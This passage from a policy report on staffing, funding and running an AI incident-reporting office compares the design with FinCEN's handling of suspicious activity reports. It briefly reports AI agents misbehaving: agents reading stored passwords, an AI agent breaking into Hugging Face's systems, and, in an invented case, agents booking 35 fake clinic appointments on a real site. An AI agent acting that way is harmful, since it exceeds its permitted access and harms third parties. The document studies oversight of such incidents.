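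Dividing the work shortens the wait more cheaply than hiring does. If somebody else does the investigations and the analyst's load stays at 80 per cent, the average wait falls to 30 hours. It falls to two hours if the analyst only sorts reports. These shorter waits are a practical reason to have a separate investigator, in addition to the legal reasons, and to keep at least one person on sorting alone.

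### When one flaw produces hundreds of reports

Reports also arrive in clusters, because news of one incident prompts other developers to look for similar ones. Mission Local reported that Anthropic and Meta publicised incidents of their own after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the state had been tracking such cases for three weeks, according to a CalMatters transcript.

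That cluster contained only a handful of serious cases, but a broader reporting duty would make the next one larger. Suppose an office with 12 analysts receives 2,000 reports a year, or fewer than 80 a fortnight. One developer finds that its agents have been reading passwords stored by a popular coding tool, and the office asks the other four developers to search their logs. Each finds 60 similar cases and reports them within a fortnight, adding 240 reports to the usual number.

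At seven hours each, these reports need 1,680 hours of work. The 12 analysts have about 77 spare hours a week between them, so they take 22 weeks to catch up. If the office had hired only enough analysts to run at 95 per cent, they would have 14 spare hours a week and would need more than two years.

The office could avoid most of this work because the three-tier scheme allows one report to cover a series of similar events. Each of the four developers could file a single report listing its 60 cases. The office would then need one hour of sorting and 20 hours of analysis for each developer, plus 400 hours for one joint investigation. The total is 484 hours, which the analysts could work through in just over six weeks.

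The office can also control the timing, since its own request set off the surge. It could set a deadline of one day for any passwords that still work, one week for a count of cases and one month for the rest. For a larger surge, it needs people it can call in. Thomas McClellan of the security company Palo Alto Networks told the same hearing that several states arrange emergency technical help in advance, so a county or water company can call for it as soon as an attack begins. An AI office could make similar agreements with national laboratories, which already test AI models and don't compete with the developers.

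### What could multiply the number of reports

A duty to report near misses would increase the workload most. The hypothetical 48,000 near-miss reports described earlier, from a single search of Anthropic's transcripts, would keep 280 analysts busy. If five developers instead each submitted a quarterly count with 40 brief descriptions, the clearinghouse would receive 800 descriptions a year. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 200 hours, or a sixth of one analyst's time.

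Automated monitors can also flag millions of events, so the number of reports depends heavily on whether developers check the alerts before reporting. McClellan said that Palo Alto's security centre receives 90 billion events a day and that software narrows them to a few cases for its 12 to 14 staff. This example suggests that very large numbers of alerts need not produce large numbers of reports, although McClellan was promoting the company's products, and an attack on a network is easier to recognise than a new kind of misbehaviour by an AI agent.

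AI-written reports are more worrying because they save time for the developer but not for the office. If a report takes 20 hours to prepare, one employee can file 75 a year, and the office needs less than half an analyst's time to handle them. If software cuts the preparation to one hour, the same employee can file 1,500, and the office needs almost nine analysts.

Members of the public can file too. If one in 10,000 of California's 39 million residents sent a report each year, the state would receive 3,900. Sorting them would take three analysts, even if no report needed a closer look. California can choose not to review these reports, but it may then miss incidents that developers did not report.

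Software security offers the best evidence that AI can multiply reports this quickly. By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent, so the number of exploited flaws grew roughly as fast as the total, and an office that dismissed the surge as noise would have missed many of them.

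Flaws are being found faster than they are fixed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4 per cent were therefore marked as fixed, although some of the others may have been too recent to have been repaired. McClellan said that Palo Alto used AI to do about three years' worth of scanning in three weeks and found 26 vulnerabilities across 130 products. The company stopped producing new software until it had fixed them. State officials told McClellan that they could not even patch the large vulnerabilities they already knew about.

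The comparison is limited because anyone can search public software for flaws, but only a developer can search its own logs, and it has reasons not to report what it finds. AI incident reports would therefore surge only if developers had a broad legal duty to report or wanted to do so.

Few incident reports are publicly known so far. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether California's portal had received any reports under SB 53. Snow replied that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents, but gave no number. Snow had earlier told legislators that what the state knew came from voluntary disclosures. In the EU, two known cases are OpenAI's notices about Hugging Face and the German wiki. California's first annual summary, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymised totals, according to the law firm ZwillGen. New York's first report is due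 a year later.

Under present law, an American office would therefore probably receive much closer to 50 reports a year than 2,000. A government should budget for the lower figure but decide now how the office will get more staff, since a single amendment to the definition of an incident could multiply the number of reports.

### What existing offices spend

FinCEN had the equivalent of 259 full-time employees in the year to September 2025, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*. That is about 18,500 SARs, or 112,000 filings of all kinds, per employee, and many employees write rules or pursue enforcement cases instead of analysing reports. If each report took seven hours, FinCEN would need 28,000 analysts for a year's SARs, Britain's financial intelligence unit would need about 5,000, and Germany's would need almost 2,000 for the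 reports it received in 2022.

Congress gave FinCEN $190.2 million for 2025, or about $40 for each SAR. Pay and benefits came to $62.7 million, an average of $242,000 per employee, and services from outside the federal government came to $67.8 million. Much of FinCEN's budget goes to running large, secure computer systems. An office with 2,000 reports would need much smaller ones.

California's plans are far smaller. The governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to set up the reporting channels that SB 53 requires, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). That is $309,000 per position, close to the figure in the workload model. The state Justice Department, whose head enforces the law, would get eight positions and $2.2 million. The administration said late amendments had kept Cal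 OES's costs out of the estimates legislators saw while considering the bill.

Two people are enough for now. At 80 per cent load, they have 2,400 hours a year. If five large developers each send four summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and each summary takes 20 hours to check, the checks will take 400 hours, which is more than the workload model's estimate for 50 incident reports. The remaining 2,000 hours would cover about 667 incident reports at three hours each. Two people cannot answer urgent calls every night, but an emergency agency with more than 1,900 positions can probably lend them a duty officer. They would struggle with a surge, and the state would lose half its capacity if one of them resigned. If the two reviewers fell behind, the eight people at the Justice Department would have little to act on.

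### What each report costs the filer

The office's budget doesn't include the time filers spend on reports. FinCEN estimated in 2024 that a SAR takes 1.98 hours. SIFMA, a securities industry body, joined four other trade associations in objecting to that figure. Its announcement, *Joint Trades to FinCEN* (2024), cites a Bank Policy Institute survey that put the time at 21.41 hours.

The two figures measure different work. The associations say that FinCEN counted little more than producing, submitting and storing the report. The survey also covers investigating the customer, collecting documents, reviewing the case a second time and approving the filing. According to the law firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor, FinCEN neither explained how it reached its estimate nor distinguished between types of filer. The associations want lighter duties, so they have an interest in a high number, but a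 bank cannot responsibly file a SAR without doing most of the work they list.

If each SAR takes 1.98 hours, a year's SARs would take about 6,300 people working full time, or 24 for every FinCEN employee. At the survey's average of 21.41 hours, which may not fit small firms, they would take about 68,500 people, or 265 per FinCEN employee. On either estimate, almost all the labour in the system goes into writing reports.

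An AI office can keep a much better balance between the time developers spend on reports and the time it spends on them itself. If developers filed 2,000 incident reports a year and each took 21.41 hours, they would spend about 43,000 hours, about three times the 14,000 the office would spend. A careful developer would do much of that work anyway to find out what went wrong. The office should still measure how long its form takes to complete and drop any question whose answer it never uses.

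### Who should pay

Annual appropriations, the usual source of funding, let legislators check whether the office is worth its cost, but they respond slowly to workload. FinCEN's appropriation stayed at $190.2 million from 2022 to 2025, while SARs grew by 12 per cent and its staff shrank by 9 per cent. The appropriation then fell to $185.2 million in 2026. A lapse in federal funding also temporarily limited access to some of FinCEN's systems and delayed its user survey. A lapse could do more harm at an AI office, which could miss a 24-hour notice if it closed during a budget dispute.

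New York will require frontier AI developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million to pay a proportionate share of the new office's operating expenses, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office's parent, the New York Department of Financial Services, told legislators that assessments on regulated firms already cover its whole budget and that it takes nothing from the state's general fund. The department has also shown that it can expand quickly by tripling the staff of its virtual currency team.

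Britain has charged an Economic Crime Levy since 2022. Firms that must follow the money laundering rules pay a fixed amount that depends on their revenue, and those with revenue below £10.2 million pay nothing. The levy doesn't rise with the number of reports a firm files, so it doesn't discourage reporting.

How a levy divides the cost matters more when there are few payers. Suppose a six-person office costs $1.8 million and is funded by five developers, four with $20 billion in revenue each and one with $500 million. Equal shares would be $360,000 each, which is 40 times as large a share of revenue for the smallest developer as for the others. If they pay in proportion to revenue, the smallest pays about $11,000 and each of the others about $447,000. Under either method, the levy would be less than 0.1% of each developer's revenue.

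A levy may make the office depend on the firms it watches. New York's financial regulator oversees over 3,000 institutions and relies little on any one of them for funding, but each large developer in this example pays a quarter of the AI office's budget. The law should therefore set the levy by formula, give developers no say in the budget and make the remaining payers cover the gap if one drops out. California already uses such a formula for its emergency telephone system. It divides the spending authorised by legislators by the number of telephone lines, up to 80 cents a month per line.

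That system also shows that steady funding does not guarantee good management. In 2018 Cal OES expected to finish a new version by 2022, at a cost of $132 million over five years and $40 million a year to run it. By March 2026 the state had spent $456.6 million, and Cal OES expected to finish in 2030. The legislature's analysts complained of too little oversight. An AI office funded by a levy should still have to defend its budget in public every year.

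Fees per report are a poor alternative. They would discourage reporting and bring in the least money when developers stopped filing, which is when the office most needs to investigate. Fines are also unreliable, and would give the office a financial reason to punish. Governments can also divert money set aside from penalties to other uses. California lent $280 million from its consumer protection penalty fund to the general budget over two years, and the fund's balance is projected to fall from $216 million to $1.9 million by mid-2027, according to the committee's agenda.

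A levy on developers is the best main source of funding, with a small appropriation to keep the office open if a developer disputes its bill. The law could let the office hire more staff, and raise the levy to cover them, whenever more than 85 per cent of its analysts' time has been committed for six months.

### Paying for technical staff

Funding alone will not fill the clearinghouse's posts. FinCEN's *Regulations Advisor Job in Washington, DC* (2026), advertised in June 2026, lists a salary of $121,785 to $187,093 a year. That is good pay for a government job, but an engineer who understands how frontier models fail can earn several times as much at an AI developer.

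Matching more of that pay would cost little because the office is so small. Raising six analysts from the top of FinCEN's range to $400,000 each would add about $1.3 million a year before benefits, or roughly $256,000 each when divided among five developers. Civil service pay rules are the harder obstacle, so the statute should exempt a few technical posts from them.

Staff on loan from developers would be cheaper still, but they would read their competitors' reports and expect to return to their old employers. Borrowing staff from universities and national laboratories avoids most of this conflict of interest. Analysts who leave to join a developer take knowledge of its rivals' failures with them, so the office should require a waiting period before they start and pay them during it.

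## Tracking what each report led to and telling the developers

Developers that pay for the office and file reports with it will want to know what the reports achieve. Banks have asked FinCEN the same question for years and have rarely received an answer, mostly because the investigators who use SARs don't record what the SARs led to.

### Why banks rarely hear back

The tax investigator who found the SAR on the invented cleaning business asked the bank for its records, so the bank knows somebody was interested. Suppose the case ends in a conviction two years later. The prosecutor shows the court the bank statements and never mentions the SAR, and the investigator's case file may not mention it either. Nobody tells the bank about the conviction, and FinCEN would have no easy way to find out that the SAR played a part in it.

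Congress tried to fix this in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. Section 6201 requires the Justice Department to give the Treasury annual statistics on how agencies use the reports, including how often they lead to a warrant, an arrest or a conviction and how long after filing they are first used. Section 6203 requires FinCEN to give each firm, as far as practicable, summary information on which of its SARs proved useful. Section 6206 requires FinCEN to publish the patterns it sees across SARs.

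The Justice Department's first report, in January 2022, contained none of the new statistics, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022). In it, 12 agencies mostly described how they used the reports. IRS Criminal Investigation and the Secret Service had some figures but never answered the department's emails. The IRS official responsible for replying had left, the Secret Service said it knew of no request, and the department had no plan for following up. FinCEN therefore had little to pass on to banks. Congress had also authorised a FinCEN office to deal with individual firms but provided no extra money for it, and FinCEN had not hired anyone to run it.

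The agencies had real difficulty tracking what each report led to. Justice Department officials told GAO that one investigation may involve more than 100 reports, only some of them useful. The law doesn't define "use". Court filings rarely cite SARs because they are confidential. Working out at the end of a long case which ones had mattered would take staff away from other cases.

GAO made two recommendations and now lists both as implemented. The Justice Department surveyed its agencies about what they could record, and in January 2023 the people who write the annual report began working with the department's statisticians. Their second report contained more figures. But the survey showed only what agencies could record, and GAO concluded that the department "may be able to" provide more statistics in the future.

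There has been some progress since. In 2025 the FBI arrested 5,957 people with a link to a SAR or currency report, and courts convicted 2,795, according to FinCEN. But a link doesn't show that the report helped, and FinCEN's review doesn't include how long it took anyone to use the reports.

FinCEN can trace results in detail when there are few cases and each has a clear purpose. Its Rapid Response Program, which helps victims of online fraud recover money sent abroad, handled 392 referrals involving $362.6 million in 2025. Foreign partners froze $182.2 million of that, and $95.5 million went back to victims within the year. An AI office with 400 reports a year would have a similar caseload. It should record each outcome as it happens, under a definition of "use" written into the law, instead of asking other agencies to reconstruct it years later.

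### The feedback banks do get

A bank might want to know whether a particular SAR helped, whether its SARs are good in general, or what to look for next. FinCEN mostly answers the last question. In 2025 it published 12 alerts, notices, advisories and trend analyses on subjects such as deepfake fraud and oil smuggling. Banks can learn from these which signs to watch for, but not whether their earlier reports were useful.

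FinCEN Exchange, a voluntary programme of meetings between officials and financial firms, is more specific. In 2025, meetings in El Paso and McAllen, Texas, dealt with fentanyl money along the border. FinCEN calls the programme a critical feedback loop, but its annual review doesn't measure whether banks file better reports after attending.

Feedback on individual cases reaches very few firms. Agencies nominate cases for FinCEN's annual awards, and FinCEN writes to the firms whose reports contributed to them. In 2025, those reports came from 1,414 institutions, about 0.4 per cent of all filers. Only firms whose reports helped receive a letter, so a bank whose SARs are consistently useless gets no feedback from this process.

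Under Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, investigators start the exchange by giving FinCEN the names of people they reasonably suspect of money laundering or terrorism. FinCEN passes the names to banks, which search their records and report any matches. In 2025, investigators made 1,065 requests covering 6,883 subjects, and banks sent back 64,259 positive responses, about nine per subject. Investigators had used the procedure in 14 of the 37 cases nominated for awards that year, though the share in ordinary investigations is probably lower. A bank also learns from a request whom investigators are interested in now, which is more than it usually learns from filing a SAR.

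Britain's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce, which started in 2015, goes further by having investigators discuss live cases with vetted staff from large banks. The staff can then search their own banks' records and file reports that the investigators are already expecting. The National Crime Agency has credited the taskforce with supporting more than 950 investigations and contributing to over 280 arrests. However, officials choose which cases to bring, and nobody knows how many of them would have succeeded without the taskforce.

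Britain's FIU also publishes a magazine and podcasts with examples of SARs that worked. In a survey that GAO cites, only 4 per cent of respondents had followed the FIU on social media, though 91 per cent of those firms found its posts useful. The evidence that feedback improves reports is therefore thin. Feedback may still help with AI incidents, mainly because developers write free-form accounts of unfamiliar failures and cannot guess which details the office needs.

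### An answer to every report

Spending an hour answering each of 400 reports a year would take the office 400 hours, a third of one analyst's time. The office should automatically acknowledge each report within an hour, giving the developer an incident number and the name of a contact. Within three working days it should send its triage decision, a sentence of explanation and a list of anything missing from the report. It should keep the numerical score as confidential as the scoring rules.

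When a case is over, the office should send the developer a letter explaining what it did, whether anyone else acted and what would reopen the case. GovAI recommends requiring developers to plan how they will fix a failure, and following up to make sure they do. The office should therefore see evidence that the fix works before it sends the letter. If other developers might have the same fault, the office should alert them without naming the company that reported it.

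If a victim sues a developer, the developer could use its closing letter to argue that the government had found nothing wrong. Each letter should therefore say that it is not a finding that the developer obeyed the law or took reasonable care, and whatever protection keeps the report out of lawsuits should also cover the letter.

Telling a developer that the office has set its report aside may also discourage it from filing the next one. Losing reports of $40 overspends does little harm, but the office should explain what would have made the event important, so that the developer doesn't stop reporting a whole category of failure because one example was trivial.

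### A control incident from start to finish

In this invented case, a developer tests its agents on a practice copy of a clinic's booking page. The practice page times out, and the agents' browser tool opens the real one. The agents book 35 appointments for people who don't exist. The booking form is public, so under the three-tier scheme the developer must file a short report within 15 days of discovering the incident.

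| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 March | The agents make the bookings |
| 8 March | The developer finds them in its logs |
| 9 March | The developer tells the clinic, which cancels the bookings |
| 18 March | The developer files its report and gets an acknowledgement |
| 22 March | The office asks which browser tool the agents used |
| 24 March | The developer names the tool, and the office's software finds a match with another developer's report, on hold since January |
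| 25 March | The office contacts the toolmaker and shows the developer a draft alert |
| 26 March | The office sends the alert to the other four developers |
| 9 April | Their replies are due; one finds 12 similar submissions from February |
| 30 April | The toolmaker releases a fix, and the developer repeats its test 500 times without a booking on the real page |
| 7 May | The office sends closing letters to both developers that reported |

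The question on 22 March was worth asking because the answer could change the decision. The analyst had scored the report 2 for severity and 2 for novelty, which meant a decision of "hold". A match with another developer's report would add two points and change the decision to "act now", but the software could not find a match without the name of the tool.

The alert went out 24 days after the bookings. The developer took six days to notice them and ten more to report them, and the office took eight to send the alert. If the office had worked twice as fast, the alert would have gone out only four days sooner. Hoefer makes a related point about the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which involved at least three different timelines. The office should record the dates of the event, its discovery, the report and the alert separately, so that nobody blames one party for another's delay.

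The 500 clean runs suggest that the fault now occurs in less than about 0.6 per cent of such tests. That is low enough to close the file if the test resembles the original conditions. The office should ask whether the practice page timed out during any of the runs, because if it never did, they don't show whether the fault was fixed.

### What an alert can safely say

The alert needs to describe the symptom, how to look for it and what to do in the meantime. Here it would tell developers to search for forms that agents submitted after a practice page timed out, and to block submissions to outside sites until the toolmaker releases a fix. It would not mention the clinic, the model or the purpose of the test.

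That also protects most trade secrets, since other developers can check their logs without knowing how the first one trains or tests its models. The developer should have one working day to object to particular details in the draft, but it should not have a veto, because a company could then delay a warning that embarrassed it.

If the fault is a security flaw that attackers could exploit, the office should tell the toolmaker first and give the other developers only a temporary precaution until there is a fix. The office could label each alert to show how widely recipients may share it, as the Traffic Light Protocol does. The federal guidance by NIST, NSA and CISA carries the protocol's most open label, which lets anyone share the document. Stricter labels limit a message to named people or to the recipient's own organisation.

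Hiding which developer reported an incident is much harder when there are only five developers. If only three companies use the browser tool, a company that didn't report the incident knows that one of the other two did. A rumour or a news story could then reveal which one. The office can promise not to name the developer, but it can't honestly promise that nobody will work out who it was. It could wait and combine several incidents in one alert, but the delay would leave other developers exposed, so waiting makes sense only for minor faults.

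Competition law raises a different problem, because rivals that exchange information can end up coordinating their business. Developers are unlikely to break the law by warning each other about a faulty browser tool, but they could if they used the same meeting to compare prices or agree to delay a product. Sending alerts through the office reduces the risk, since developers need not talk to each other directly. The statute could also exempt the exchange of safety information from antitrust law, as Congress did for cyber threat information in 2015, without extending the exemption to prices, customers or release dates. Legal permission doesn't guarantee much sharing, though. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets banks share suspicions with each other, and more than 7,200 institutions have registered to use it, but only about 1.4 per cent of SARs in 2025 referred to it.

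The developers' own agreement would probably not cover the clinic bookings. The Future of Life Institute says the agreement is narrow and concerns national security and public safety, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum treats information sharing as a continuous exchange in several directions, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a government body. An alert connects the two by giving competitors information they can use from one company's formal notice.

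### What the public will see

Existing rules do little to ensure that lessons from incidents are shared. GovAI points out that the EU regime doesn't require developers to share them routinely across the industry. The voluntary US federal practices advise developers to share information with the government and the public, but they cannot oblige the three agencies that wrote them to reply to a report or warn anyone else.

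McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* explains that the state's Department of Technology must review the law each year and recommend updates. California's anonymised annual summary, due from 2027, could inform that review if it is good enough.

A summary that only counts incidents would be nearly useless to engineers. If it lists one loss-of-control incident, they learn nothing they can apply, and journalists will probably still guess which developer was involved. A paragraph on how the failure happened and which safeguard would have stopped it would be much more useful to everyone else, while revealing little more about that developer. The office could also combine several years of reports when describing rare failures, so that the developers are harder to identify.

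Incident counts also need to be compared with how much the systems are used. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain that a raw count mixes the true rate of failure with the scale of use and people's willingness to report. Their best example is self-driving cars, because California requires companies testing them to report both collisions and miles driven. AI agents have no agreed equivalent of a mile, but the number of tasks they attempt would be a start. If incidents rise from 20 to 30 while tasks rise from 100 million to 300 million, the rate has halved even though the count has risen by half. For this to work, developers would have to count tasks in the same way, and a two-day task offers more chances to fail than a two-minute one.

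### Five measures and how to game them

The office should also publish figures on its own work. The warning levels below are guesses for an office that receives a few hundred reports a year, and the office should revise them once it has some experience.

| Measure | Warning level | How to game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from report to first decision | More than three working days | Put every report on hold on the first day | Publish the age of the oldest open report and the share of holds that analysts later change |
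| Share of reports with a recorded outcome after six months | Below 95 per cent | Enter "no action" in bulk | Have the outside auditor check a sample against the files |
| Share that changed a safeguard somewhere within a year | Below 5 per cent, or half the previous year's figure | Count trivial changes, or discourage doubtful reports | Require a test result for each change, and list the filer's own changes separately |
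| Repeat incidents of one type after an alert | Two at developers that received the alert | Split one type into several | Let someone outside the office decide which incidents match |
| Serious events first learned from the press or a victim | Any severe event, or more than one in ten of the rest | File an hour before the story appears | Count a report as early only if it arrives at least two working days before publication |

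The office should count repeat incidents by the date they happened, not the date it heard about them. In the clinic case, the 12 submissions another developer found in April dated from February. The developer found them because the alert worked, so counting them as repeats would make a successful warning look like a failure.

The safeguard measure varies widely from year to year when there are few reports. If an office receives 50 reports a year and each has a 6 per cent chance of changing a safeguard, it will average three changes a year, but in about 19 per cent of years there will be one or none. If the figure falls below the warning level, someone should therefore read the year's files before anyone cuts the budget or changes the reporting rules.

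The last measure is the hardest for the office to manipulate, because other people control when an event becomes public. Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. California's emergency office told legislators on 10 August that it had been tracking the incident for three weeks, which suggests that it started only after Hugging Face's announcement. A California clearinghouse would probably have had to record that it learned of the year's best-known AI incident from the victim.
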